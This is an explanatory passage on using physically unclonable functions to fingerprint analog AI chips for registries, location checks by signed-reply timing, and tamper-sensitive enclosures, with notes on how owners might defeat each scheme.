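Analog chips are easy to tell apart because of the same small manufacturing differences that make them hard to verify. A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns these differences into a code that identifies the chip. One kind compares the two ring oscillators in each pair, giving a 1 if the first runs faster and a 0 otherwise. Comparing neighbouring oscillators cancels most of the variation shared across the chip. With 256 independent pairs, a chip has a 256-bit fingerprint that even its manufacturer can't deliberately reproduce.

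A fingerprint is useful only if it varies much less between readings of the same chip than between different chips. Suppose a chip has a 256-bit fingerprint and 5% of the bits flip from one reading to the next. Two readings of the same chip would differ in about 13 bits, while readings of two different chips would differ in about 128. A registry could accept any reading that differs from the recorded fingerprint in up to 64 bits. A healthy chip would almost never fail, and the chance of mistaking one random chip for another would be below one in a trillion. Heat and ageing increase the differences between readings of the same chip, and patterns shared by chips from the same factory reduce the differences between chips, so testers have to measure real error rates over a chip's full temperature range and lifetime.

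Using the fingerprint as a secret key is harder because every bit must be right. With a 5% flip rate, the chance of reading all 256 bits correctly is 0.95^256, or about two in a million. Designers therefore add error correction, which needs extra bits.

The best features for fingerprinting an analog AI chip are those that last, such as defective cells and differences between converters. Programming noise would be a poor choice because it changes whenever the operator rewrites the weights. But lasting features aren't necessarily secret. The flash cluster's software already keeps a list of defective columns, and anyone with such a list could imitate the chip's answers on another computer. A secure fingerprint also needs features that the owner can't easily read out.

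Ansari mentions PUFs as a possible basis for chip registries but notes that their security and feasibility need more research. PUFs could also support location checks, in which a trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million in total over several years. The check doesn't depend on how the chip computes, but it fails if the owner can move the key to another computer near the server. A key derived from the chip's own physical features makes that harder.

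Petrie and Aarne suggest building a physical unclonable function (PUF) into the enclosure itself. It could, for example, derive a key from the electrical properties of a fine conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls. Cutting the mesh would change those properties and destroy the key, even if the enclosure had no battery. But producing the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. When the chip uses the key, it also passes through ordinary wires and memory, where an attacker with laboratory equipment might read it.
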